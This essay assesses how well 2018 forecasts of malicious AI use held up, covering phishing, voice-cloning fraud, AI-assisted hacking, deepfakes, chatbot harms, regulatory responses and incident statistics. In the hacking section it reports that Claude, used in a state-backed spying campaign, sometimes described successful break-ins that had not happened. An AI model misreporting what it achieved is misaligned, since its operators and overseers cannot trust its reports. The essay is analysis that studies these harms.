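Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some of their examples were already happening on a small scale, so some of their successes were hardly forecasts. In the month their report came out, Human Rights Watch described a police system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources to flag people for investigation. In the report's fictional story, the police arrest a man who has posted angry rants and bought smoke bombs for a protest. Many of the people flagged in Xinjiang were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, who had not protested against anything, and using an unusual amount of electricity could be enough to get someone flagged.

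Brundage and colleagues reasoned best about phishing. Attackers used to choose between sending a generic message to millions of people and writing convincing ones by hand for a few, and the group expected AI to ease that trade-off. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested the idea on 101 people. 54 per cent of those sent automatically written personal emails clicked on a link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for a generic message. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the tie with the experts is uncertain, but the advantage over the generic message is too large to be due to chance. It is harder to establish how many real attacks work this way, because victims can't tell who or what wrote an email.

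The physical threats have been the slowest to arrive. In another of the scenarios, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside recognises a finance minister and kills her. Drones carrying explosives have since become common, especially in Ukraine, but people steer most of them, and the Islamic State was already using remotely piloted ones before 2018. Brundage and colleagues had noticed that robotics was advancing more slowly than other parts of AI, but they didn't adjust their scenarios to reflect this.

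### Cloned voices

Brundage and colleagues wrote that programs were learning to imitate individual voices and saw no obvious reason why the imitations could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. Thirteen months later, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a phone call in which he thought he heard his boss in Germany. By 2023, callers were using the cloned voices of children and grandchildren to tell families that a relative was in trouble and needed money.

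The first official American count of AI-related scams covers 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) says the FBI received 22,364 complaints that year, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land puts the totals for all online crime at 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion, so AI appeared in about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

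Cloned voices account for only part of these losses, because the FBI's category also includes fake profiles, identity documents and videos, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Investment scams made up $632 million of the losses, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported. The remaining $261 million is the most that calls from supposed relatives in distress can have cost in the recorded cases. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts older adults' share of the AI-related losses at $352 million.

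The true figures could be much higher. The FBI counted complaints that referred to AI, and a victim who still believes she heard her grandson won't mention AI. The bureau said the losses might be understated. Reported and estimated losses also differ widely for scams of every kind. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in reported losses and estimates of more than $500 billion a year. No earlier count exists to compare with the FBI's, so the FBI's count does not show how fast the problem is growing.

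The main new American rule on impersonation fraud does not seem to cover scammers who clone a voice to pose as a victim's grandson. The final rule, which the FTC (2024) published on 1 March 2024, bans the impersonation of governments and businesses. It lets the agency seek civil penalties and makes it easier to recover victims' money, which had become difficult after the Supreme Court limited the agency's powers in 2021. The rule covers a fraudster who clones a voice to pose as a tax official, and posing as a relative is still fraud under other laws.

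The FTC had seen this gap. When it finalised the rule, it also proposed to ban the impersonation of individuals, and warned that AI deepfakes threatened to "turbocharge" the problem. The proposal would also have made suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that impersonators would use their goods or services, according to the FTC's hearing notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*. This could have covered sellers of voice-cloning software. The hearing took place on 17 January 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. One question at issue was whether to change the rule's title. The agency was still using the old one in September 2026, which suggests that it had not adopted the proposal.

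That month the FTC (2026) opened another review, this time of the online platforms that carry scammers' advertisements. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency's complaint that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". The FTC did not propose specific changes, according to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026), and it took comments until 30 November, according to PolicyRisk's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*. Focusing on advertisements is sensible because, on the FBI's figures, most recorded AI-related losses come from investment scams, and scammers often find investors through advertising. However, a rule about advertisements would not address scam phone calls to grandparents.

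### Automated hacking

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no public evidence that anyone had used AI in a real cyberattack. The winning program in a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had done badly against human experts. The researchers expected hacking tools to outperform people eventually, "though perhaps not for some time".

Little changed in the five years covered by Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023 chatbots could explain code and write short programs, but a serious attack still depended on skilled people. In August 2025, however, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The criminal had also used Claude to examine stolen financial records and work out how much to demand. The 2018 report had listed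 a very similar use of AI, estimating a victim's wealth and willingness to pay.

In November Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude's output sometimes described successes that had not happened.

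By late 2026 AI systems could find serious flaws in widely used software and carry out much of an attack. Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws first, so much depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs. The paper also anticipated this. In its WannaLaugh story, large companies and some governments become safer, while criminals exploit old phones and household devices that nobody has updated. The paper predicted that small companies, poorer governments and private individuals would be the hardest to protect. A count of AI-assisted break-ins by type of victim would test that prediction, but victims often don't know whether their attacker used AI.

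The predictions were right about the direction of change but expected it somewhat too soon. Someone assessing them in February 2023 would have judged automated hacking exaggerated, and would have had to revise that judgment within three years.

### What the authors made of deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes spread on Reddit while Brundage and colleagues were writing, and they added a paragraph about them to the chapter on political security, in a discussion of what media platforms can do about false content. They did not mention the women whose faces were in the videos. They noted that the people who posted the videos had clearly labelled them as fictitious, but still took the realism of some as an early sign that "seeing is believing" would decline. They thought the crackdown by Reddit and other sites had probably slowed the spread of the tool used to make them.

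The remark about labels shows that they thought the danger was viewers being deceived. A label helps with that, but it does not help a woman whose classmates or colleagues pass round a fake nude of her, because they can humiliate her with a picture that everybody knows is fake.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, which would include making sexual images of someone to degrade her. But it sorted threats into three domains, which were digital security (computer systems), physical security (people's bodies and infrastructure) and political security (public debate and government). Sexual abuse does not clearly fit any of these, whereas fabricated video already had a place under political security. The workshop behind the report had drawn on experts in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous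 weapons and counterterrorism, and people with that training ask which system an attacker could subvert. A list arranged by victim would have started with the people already being hurt, who in early 2018 were women.

The report did not cover harm to chatbot users for a different reason. It was limited to harm that someone intends, and the families who sued OpenAI and Character Technologies did not need to show that the companies wanted anyone to die. Brundage and colleagues did foresee that convincing chatbots might win people's trust through longer conversations, but they imagined a swindler behind the chatbot. It would be unfair to count the deaths as a miss, since the report stated plainly what it left out. Still, a government that had used its list as a general guide to the dangers of AI would have been unprepared for these deaths.

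### Ranking the threats

A later list used a more formal method. University College London's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) announced the results of a study by its researchers Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin. In February 2019 they had brought together 31 people from universities, business, the police, defence and government for two days to consider crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years.

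The participants worked in six groups. Each group judged the crimes on four qualities: harm to victims, gain to the criminal, how easy the crime would be to commit and how hard it would be to stop. For each quality, the group arranged the crimes on a grid of seven columns, worth from −3 to +3. The grid had room for only one crime in each of the end columns and four in the middle, so a group could not call everything extreme. The researchers averaged the groups' scores, put them on a common scale and combined them like this:

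threat = the smaller of (ease + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + gain)

Because the formula takes the smaller sum, a crime ranks high only if it is both feasible and damaging. A crime that scored 2 for feasibility and −1 for impact would score −1 overall.

The participants ranked impersonation by audio or video highest of the 18 kinds of crime. One example was a criminal posing as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, which is much closer to what has happened to real victims of voice cloning than anything in the 2018 report. The top group also included tailored phishing, large-scale blackmail, fake news written by AI, attacks on systems that AI controls and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but there is no known case of a terrorist using one as a weapon. The participants ranked cyberattacks that learn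 from experience in the middle because they were unsure that criminals could manage them, but that ranking now looks too low.

The ranking has a blind spot similar to the one in the 2018 report. Participants gave AI-assisted stalking a low harm score. They accepted that it can be devastating but thought a crime against a single person could not operate at scale. Sexual deepfakes had no category of their own, although by the time of publication Deeptrace had found that they made up nearly all deepfake videos online. Nudification tools proved the assumption about scale wrong, because one tool can serve many thousands of users who each pick their own victim.

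The two lists agree on phishing and on fabricated audio and video. But the UCL researchers had read and cited the 2018 report, so this agreement is weaker support than it would be if the lists were independent.

### What a score leaves open

A different choice of threats would have changed the marks. The 2018 report also mentions self-aiming sniper rifles that unskilled attackers could use, and crowds of AI agents that imitate human visitors to overwhelm a website. Ten threats chosen mainly from the chapter on physical security would make the report look alarmist. The report also attached no probabilities to its scenarios, so there was no penalty for adding another, and a longer list will contain more correct predictions even if its authors know no more.

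The same problem arises in choosing a list, because lists cover different harms. Anyone who waits for a harm to occur and then looks for a list that contains it will usually find one, and will conclude that the experts saw it coming. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, an academic review from the same period, relied on published work such as experiments in automated fraud on social media and in the manipulation of simulated markets. A list compiled that way will seldom include anything impossible, but it will tend to miss whatever nobody has tried yet. DeepMind's 2021 catalogue covers bad advice from chatbots, which the 2018 report leaves out.

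The wording of the predictions also makes them hard to check. Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to grow "absent the development of adequate defenses". If an attack never comes, they can credit the defences, some of which their own report may have prompted. For example, it recommended that researchers consider withholding dangerous work, and a year later OpenAI, where three of the authors worked, held back GPT-2. There is no way to test how much difference the report made.

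The report quotes one forecast with a date. In a 2017 survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The year passed without a widely accepted public case, but that does not prove them wrong. As Brundage and colleagues pointed out, it is often hard to tell from a successful attack whether AI, simple automation or a person carried it out. The forecast could have been checked only if the survey had specified what evidence of AI would count.

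## Who took responsibility for each harm, and when?

Congress took more than seven years to put a federal agency in charge of sexual deepfakes. The FCC ruled on cloned voices in automated calls 18 days after one such call imitated President Biden. The table below lists who acted at each stage in the three main cases and in voice fraud, where criminals use a cloned voice to get money.

| Harm | Forecast | First cases | Public scandal | Assignment | Routine handling |
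|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Law professors, July 2018 | Reporters at Motherboard, December 2017 | Reporters and X users, January 2024 (Taylor Swift images) | Congress, May 2025, names the FTC | FTC complaint site, May 2026 |
| Disinformation | Researchers, February 2018 | Meta removes a fake Zelensky video, March 2022 | Voters and reporters, January 2024 (Biden calls) | FCC, February 2024, for phone calls only | None, except for phone calls |
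| Chatbot deaths | DeepMind researchers, December 2021 | A widow and *La Libre*, March 2023 | Sewell Setzer's mother sues, October 2024 | New York legislature, May 2025, names the attorney general | Partial: New York penalties from November 2025, California reports from July 2027 |
| Voice fraud | Researchers, February 2018 | An insurer, after a theft in March 2019 | Reporters and an FTC alert, March 2023 (calls to families) | FCC, February 2024, for automated calls | FBI complaint centre, with a separate AI count since 2026 |

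Some of these entries depend on whether state laws count. Congress has passed nothing on companion chatbots, so the entry for assignment is a state law, and chatbot deaths would still have no responsible body if only federal laws counted. Levy (2026) reported in October, in *New York State Bans 'Unsafe' Chatbots for Kids*, that states have continued to add to their rules. Counting state laws for every harm would make the assignment of responsibility for sexual deepfakes look much quicker, because Virginia's extended criminal law took effect in July 2019, 19 months after the first cases. Texas's 2019 law on election deepfakes came more than two years before the Zelensky video.

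Euler Hermes, the insurer in the voice fraud row, covered the British energy company that lost €220,000. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) relied on the insurer's account, and The Washington Post obtained further details from Euler Hermes, which would not name its customer. The insurer helped make voice fraud public more than four years before the FCC ruled on it.

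### Counting the delay

The next table measures the time from each of three starting points to assignment, in whole months between the dates above.

| Harm | From forecast | From first case | From scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 6 years 10 months | 7 years 5 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Disinformation (calls only) | 6 years | 1 year 11 months | 18 days |
| Chatbot deaths | 3 years 5 months | 2 years 2 months | 7 months |
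| Voice fraud | 6 years | 4 years 11 months | 11 months |

For sexual deepfakes, seven years and five months passed between December 2017 and May 2025. The FTC began to enforce the platform duty a year later, eight years and five months after December 2017. New York's attorney general could seek penalties six months after the state passed its chatbot law. Victims of voice fraud did not have to wait, because the FBI was already taking complaints about online fraud in 2019.

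The FCC's ruling appears in two rows, and it looks prompt in one and slow in the other. It belongs in both because the FCC (2024) justified it partly by the use of cloned voices to extort money from families. The 18-day figure slightly overstates how quickly the commission acted. According to Cooley's *FCC* (2024), the commission already had an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls, and its chairwoman had proposed the ruling a week before the vote.

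The starting point for chatbot deaths is even more open to dispute. Governments look slow if we count 49 years from Weizenbaum's 1976 book, and quick if we count 15 months from Setzer's death, which Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) dates to February 2024. The first documented case is usually the fairest starting point for judging a government, because officials could have known from then on that the harm was real. The forecast is a better starting point for asking whether anyone listened to the warning.

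Most of the delay came before the scandal. Sexual deepfakes existed for just over six years before the Swift images spread, and a federal law followed 16 months later. In all four rows, responsibility was assigned within a year and a half of the scandal. This fits Hilgartner and Bosk's view that a problem has to win public attention before institutions take it up. But the pattern is partly due to hindsight, because it is tempting to pick the scandal that a law followed. The 2019 alarm over political deepfakes also got heavy newspaper coverage and led to a Senate bill, but Congress passed no general ban. If that alarm were counted as the scandal, the disinformation row would show a delay of about five years between the scandal and the assignment of responsibility.

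### What made a harm easy to assign

Having an identifiable victim doesn't seem to explain why responsibility for some harms was assigned so much faster than for others. The actresses in the first sexual deepfakes were among the most recognisable women in the world, and Congress still took seven years to act. A victim may still be close to necessary, and probably helps a harm become a scandal. Disinformation usually has no single victim, and it is the only harm in the table with no responsible body, except when it is spread by phone calls.

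How quickly someone took responsibility for each harm depended more on whether it fit an existing legal category. The FCC only had to decide that a cloned voice was "artificial" under a 1991 law, and Virginia only had to add fakes to an existing offence. Garcia did not need a chatbot law either. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, she sued for wrongful death, product liability, negligence and unfair business practices, and seven months later the judge let most of the case proceed. No comparable category covers political lies, most of which are legal in the United States, and the First Amendment would defeat many attempts to prohibit them.

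Existing legal categories keep their limits when they are applied to AI harms. The 1991 law, for instance, applies only to telephone calls. British criminal law is designed for human offenders. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, said in a March 2026 debate that a child whom a chatbot has entrapped has "nowhere to turn", because the police do not treat a chatbot as a person and so have nobody to pursue (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

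The third candidate, a company with a duty, is partly circular, because assigning responsibility often means creating that duty. A better question is whether the law allows anyone to hold a company responsible. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. A woman depicted in a deepfake in 2018 could therefore pursue the person who made it, if she could find him, but had little chance of holding the site liable. A chatbot's words come from the company's own product, so families knew whom to sue. This probably explains much of the difference between seven years and two. Responsibility for voice fraud is even harder to assign, because the caller hides and the firm that sold the cloning software may have no legal duty to the victim.

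New York assigned what Gusfield calls political responsibility while causal responsibility was still in dispute. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI told a court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam Raine's death. New York's law, which took effect that month, required chatbot operators to have a crisis protocol whether or not a court had found them at fault.

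Having an act that an official can check matters most in the last stage, when someone has to run the system. An official can compare two timestamps to tell whether a platform removed an image within 48 hours, but would first have to decide what is false to tell whether the platform has reduced disinformation.

On 14 April 2026, British MPs backed a 48-hour takedown duty for intimate images, with criminal liability for senior executives, and rejected a proposal to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). The comparison is useful because the same chamber made both decisions on the same day. It is limited because the government preferred to regulate chatbots under the Online Safety Act (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*), and governments with a majority usually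 win such votes.

The four harms show that no single factor guarantees responsibility will be assigned quickly. Disinformation, which has the fewest of the four factors, has had the worst outcome. Because the factors tend to occur together, four harms are too few to separate their effects.

### The chatbots that Ofcom could not investigate

Sometimes the regulator everyone expects to act lacks the power to do so. On 3 February 2026, three weeks after opening its case against X, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service.

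The Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, does not search several websites or databases for its answers and cannot generate pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, it generally does not cover pictures that the chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. For example, if a man uses Grok on X to make and post a picture of a colleague in a bikini, Ofcom can ask whether X dealt properly with that risk. Ofcom generally cannot do this if he makes the same picture with a standalone chatbot that has no sharing feature.

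The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigation of both X and xAI on the day of Ofcom's announcement. Again, a regulator took responsibility under an older category of law. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* considers data protection the more straightforward route, because whether a company used personal data lawfully is a familiar question.

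On 16 February the prime minister promised an amendment to close the gap. Macfarlanes wrote that the loophole had been "identified and addressed in weeks", but only the promise came that quickly. In March the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government instead proposed a power to write regulations later, and Kidron objected that its amendment did not even define a chatbot. When the Commons debated both proposals on 14 April, a minister said the power would remove any ambiguity over services like Grok and promised a progress report by the end of the year, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. MPs then rejected the Lords' proposal.

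The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April. It includes the 48-hour takedown duty and new offences for making or supplying tools that generate intimate images (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties*, 2026). For chatbots in general, it only lets a minister extend the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out that this power concerns illegal content and uses, so a chatbot could still produce dangerous but legal material.

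On 8 December, ten months after Ofcom described the gap, the government opened a consultation on which services to cover and what to require of them. It will close on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The regulations would let Ofcom investigate and fine the companies they cover. Parents may still have nowhere to complain, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, as Kidron told the Lords.

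### Owners that withdrew

American disinformation policy had the opposite problem, because it lost bodies that were already responsible for part of the problem. The FBI set up a task force on foreign influence in 2017, after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. In 2019 Congress authorised the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which became part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies. Neither was founded to deal with AI, but both could deal with foreign operations that used it. On this measure, someone was responsible for part of the problem before the forecasts in the table appeared.

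Before the 2024 election, the center regularly told the public what foreign governments were doing. One notice was about a Russian video that purported to show mail-in ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* credits this openness with helping officials of both parties debunk the video quickly.

In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force, Newsday reported. The administration also closed related units at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department. On 20 August, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that other parts of the intelligence community would absorb the center's remaining work. By law, the center cannot formally close until 2028.

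ODNI's *Fact Sheet* calls the change "refocusing" and describes an organisation that had become bloated and politicised. Officials also called the center redundant. Just Security, which opposes the decision, replies that the center never recommended censoring anyone and that it had exposed Iranian efforts against Trump as well as Russian efforts for him. The charge of redundancy is the weakest of the three, because the administration had already closed the other bodies most likely to do the same work.

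Military agencies later took on some of the responsibility. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*, reported on 28 September, 36 days before the midterms, that the defence secretary had told military cyber and intelligence agencies to make elections a priority. By then the government had cut thousands of workers whose job was to keep elections secure, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*. Peters and Hogwood would recognise this as a kind of succession, but the military agencies have different strengths from their predecessors. They are better placed to disrupt operators abroad than to tell voters in Pennsylvania that a video is fake.

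A university can withdraw too. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied the abuse of social media, including influence operations and the sexual exploitation of children. In June 2024 Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that its founding director had left, its research director's contract had not been renewed, and it would no longer research elections. Conservative groups had sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, alleging that they had helped the government censor speech, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars on the defence. A US House committee had also demanded documents, including some from students.

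Stanford denied this account. The Stanford Internet Observatory wrote that the university had not dismantled it because of outside pressure, that its founding grants were running out, and that staff would continue some research on misinformation around the 2024 election. The two accounts contradict each other on the election work but agree that the child safety work would continue.

That agreement is informative because it comes from a single laboratory, where both lines of work had the same university and money troubles. Critics attacked the laboratory's work on elections, where any finding is likely to help one party and embarrass the other. Almost nobody in American politics campaigns against protecting children from sexual exploitation. Responsibility for a harm therefore seems to last longer when both parties want someone to take it. This may matter as much as any of the four factors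 that make a harm easy to assign.

### Insurers back away

Insurers exposed an early voice fraud, but they have been slower to deal with the harms people sue AI companies over. General liability insurance covers claims that a business injured somebody. Most older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an injury caused by a chatbot even though the insurer never priced that risk. This "silent" cover gives insurers some reason to ask what safeguards their customers have.

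In 2025 the large American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Their definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained system that can create content, including text, images, audio, video and code.

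The broadest Verisk form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that normally includes libel and invasion of privacy. A company with that exclusion would probably have to pay out of its own funds for both a death linked to a chatbot and a fake nude image. A narrower form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which would leave a death covered. The remaining form removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

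It is too early to say how much this changes. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) found that nobody knew how many insurers had adopted the forms, and no leading case had tested how courts would read them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, argued that without exclusions some insurers would refuse risky customers. In October, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Both men have a commercial interest, since Verisk sells policy wording and Marsh earns money by finding cover for its clients.

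An insurer may be able to refuse a chatbot claim even without an exclusion. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* describes a ruling on whether insurers had to defend Meta against lawsuits over its social media products. Liability policies generally cover accidents, and the court reasoned that the harm was not accidental because Meta had intended the design choices that kept people engaged. Barnes & Thornburg doubts this reasoning, because manufacturers design all their products on purpose. If other courts adopt it, families who prove that a company made its chatbot emotionally engaging on purpose will also weaken the company's claim on its insurer, and a small company without insurance may be unable to pay them. *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* predicts disputes over such cases in every kind of insurance programme.

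The exclusions may be temporary. Fenwick compares them with insurance against hacking, which older policies covered without mentioning it until insurers excluded it and then sold it separately. The start-up Testudo told S&P Global that it wanted to enter the market for AI risks early. Unlike an exclusion, a separate AI policy would make the insurer something like an owner, because the insurer would lose money whenever a customer's safeguards failed and could demand better ones as a condition of cover.

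### What researchers did after agencies took over

Researchers who worry about AI are often divided into an AI safety community, concerned mainly with loss of control and catastrophe, and an AI ethics community, concerned mainly with harm to people now. Many researchers work on both kinds of problem. If either community had considered these harms resolved once an agency took responsibility for them, its research on them should have declined.

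That did not happen with disinformation. In June 2024, four months after the FCC's ruling, Nahema Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published an analysis of about 200 reported cases of AI misuse. Impersonation of real people was prominent among them. Hackenburg, who led the 2026 experiments on persuasion, works at the British government's AI Security Institute, which also studies catastrophic risks. The Brennan Center was still testing image generators a month before the midterms. But the FCC had taken responsibility only for phone calls, so most of the subject remained open to others.

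Work on chatbots and mental health also continued after New York passed its law, though much of it came from outside both communities. Perlis and Østergaard, who published their studies in 2026, are psychiatrists. OpenAI's staff test how its models respond to people in distress, but they answer to a company that is being sued over the same subject.

The evidence is more limited for sexual deepfakes. Stanford continued its work on child safety, and researchers counted images generated by Grok in January 2026, after the Take It Down Act was signed but before it was enforced. The main figures on voice fraud now come from the FBI, which can count only people who file complaints.

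## Does regulation mean that the harm is under control?

Once people can report a harm on a form, newspapers have less reason to write about it. Coverage may fall because the harm has become rarer or only because people have got used to it, so finding out which requires measuring the harm itself.

### Getting used to danger

The best-known account of an organisation getting used to danger is about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings for years. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes their repeated attempts to fix the problem, including with a heat-resistant putty. Earlier flights kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem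 as an acceptable risk.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. Under the original design, the rings should not have been damaged at all, but engineers judged the damage from each flight against what they had accepted after earlier flights. No single step looked reckless, but together the steps moved the standard a long way. Vaughan at first thought managers had broken safety rules, but the apparent violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules", she told Times Higher Education.

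A platform can obey every rule on intimate images while the number of images grows, because the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline applies to each request separately. A regulator that compares each year's total only with the previous year's could also come to accept a level that would have shocked people at the start.

In other ways, fake nudes are unlike O-rings. Engineers could misread the damaged rings as harmless because they hurt nobody until the disaster, whereas a fake nude hurts someone as soon as her classmates see it. NASA could have stopped launching shuttles, but no organisation has that kind of control over fake nudes. Legislators have made the formal standards stricter since 2019, so any drift must be in how much abuse people tolerate in practice.

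Some evidence suggests that the British public has not grown indifferent. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) includes a poll in which 82 per cent of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. But people can support a strict law and still pay little attention to new cases.

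### What the counts measure

The IWF, which has some of the best figures on AI-made abuse, confirmed 6,310 AI-made images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). The total for all of 2025 was 4,512 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

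An increase of 40 per cent in half the time is alarming, but 2025 was a low year for still images. The trend in the charity's annual figures depends heavily on what is counted. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which may contain many images, while Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* counts videos. The approximate figures below come from subtracting the videos from the combined total and working back from the charity's announced 14 per cent rise.

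| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | Up more than 260-fold |
| Still images | About 7,000 | About 4,600 | Down about a third |

Offenders seem to have moved from still images to video in 2025, but the number of still images rose again in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 12,600 still images, far more than in either earlier year.

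Totals also leave out severity. According to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 65 per cent of the AI-made videos fell into the most serious category in British law, compared with 43 per cent of other videos. The totals are not counts of children either, because some creators make large sets of images of the same child, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

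AI-made material is still a small share of the total, as the IWF (2026) acknowledges. It accounted for 491 of the 312,030 reports that the IWF confirmed in 2025, or about one in 635. The true share may be higher, since analysts could mistake a realistic fake for a photograph.

Children's own complaints to Report Remove, a British service where under-18s can ask for help getting sexual images of themselves off the internet, are a different kind of evidence. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 that involved images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Children have been able to say so only since 2025, so part of the rise could come from growing familiarity with the option. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* adds that the figures include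 images altered without AI.

Surveys suggest that most victims never appear in such figures. Thorn, an American child safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report. About one in eight knew someone who had been the target of a fake nude, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. Britain has about 4 million people aged 13 to 17. Even if the share of victims among them were only a tenth of Thorn's, that would be about 24,000 people, roughly 60 times the number of reports in 2025. The comparison is rough, because Thorn asked whether it had ever happened, while the reports cover a single year.

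The wording of a survey also affects what it measures. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found that 15 per cent of high school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. This figure measures awareness rather than the number of victims, since a thousand students can know about a single picture. To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask similar groups the same question year after year.

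### Why incident counts rise

Two collections try to cover AI harms of every kind. The AI Incident Database, which went public in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group news reports about the same event into one incident. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that has collected thousands of incidents by using software to pick them out of the world's news. The two totals are not comparable, and neither measures the number of victims, so the 3 million sexualised images that researchers attributed to Grok could be counted as a single incident.

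Both collections depend heavily on journalists, so their totals rise with press attention and the number of people using AI, as well as with harm. If an image tool has 10 million users, and 100 in every million make a fake nude of one person they know, it has 1,000 victims in its first year. If the company then improves its filters and the rate falls by 60 per cent, to 40 in a million, but the tool grows to 50 million users, the number of victims doubles to 2,000.

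Suppose that a harm has 1,000 victims in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 3,000 in its third. Journalists report one case in 50 in the first year, one in 20 in the second, after a scandal, and one in 100 in the third, when editors are tired of the story. A database built from their articles would record 20 incidents, then 100, then 30. Anyone relying on it would conclude that the harm fell sharply in the third year, when it actually rose by half. News-based counts are therefore least reliable when people may have got used to a harm.

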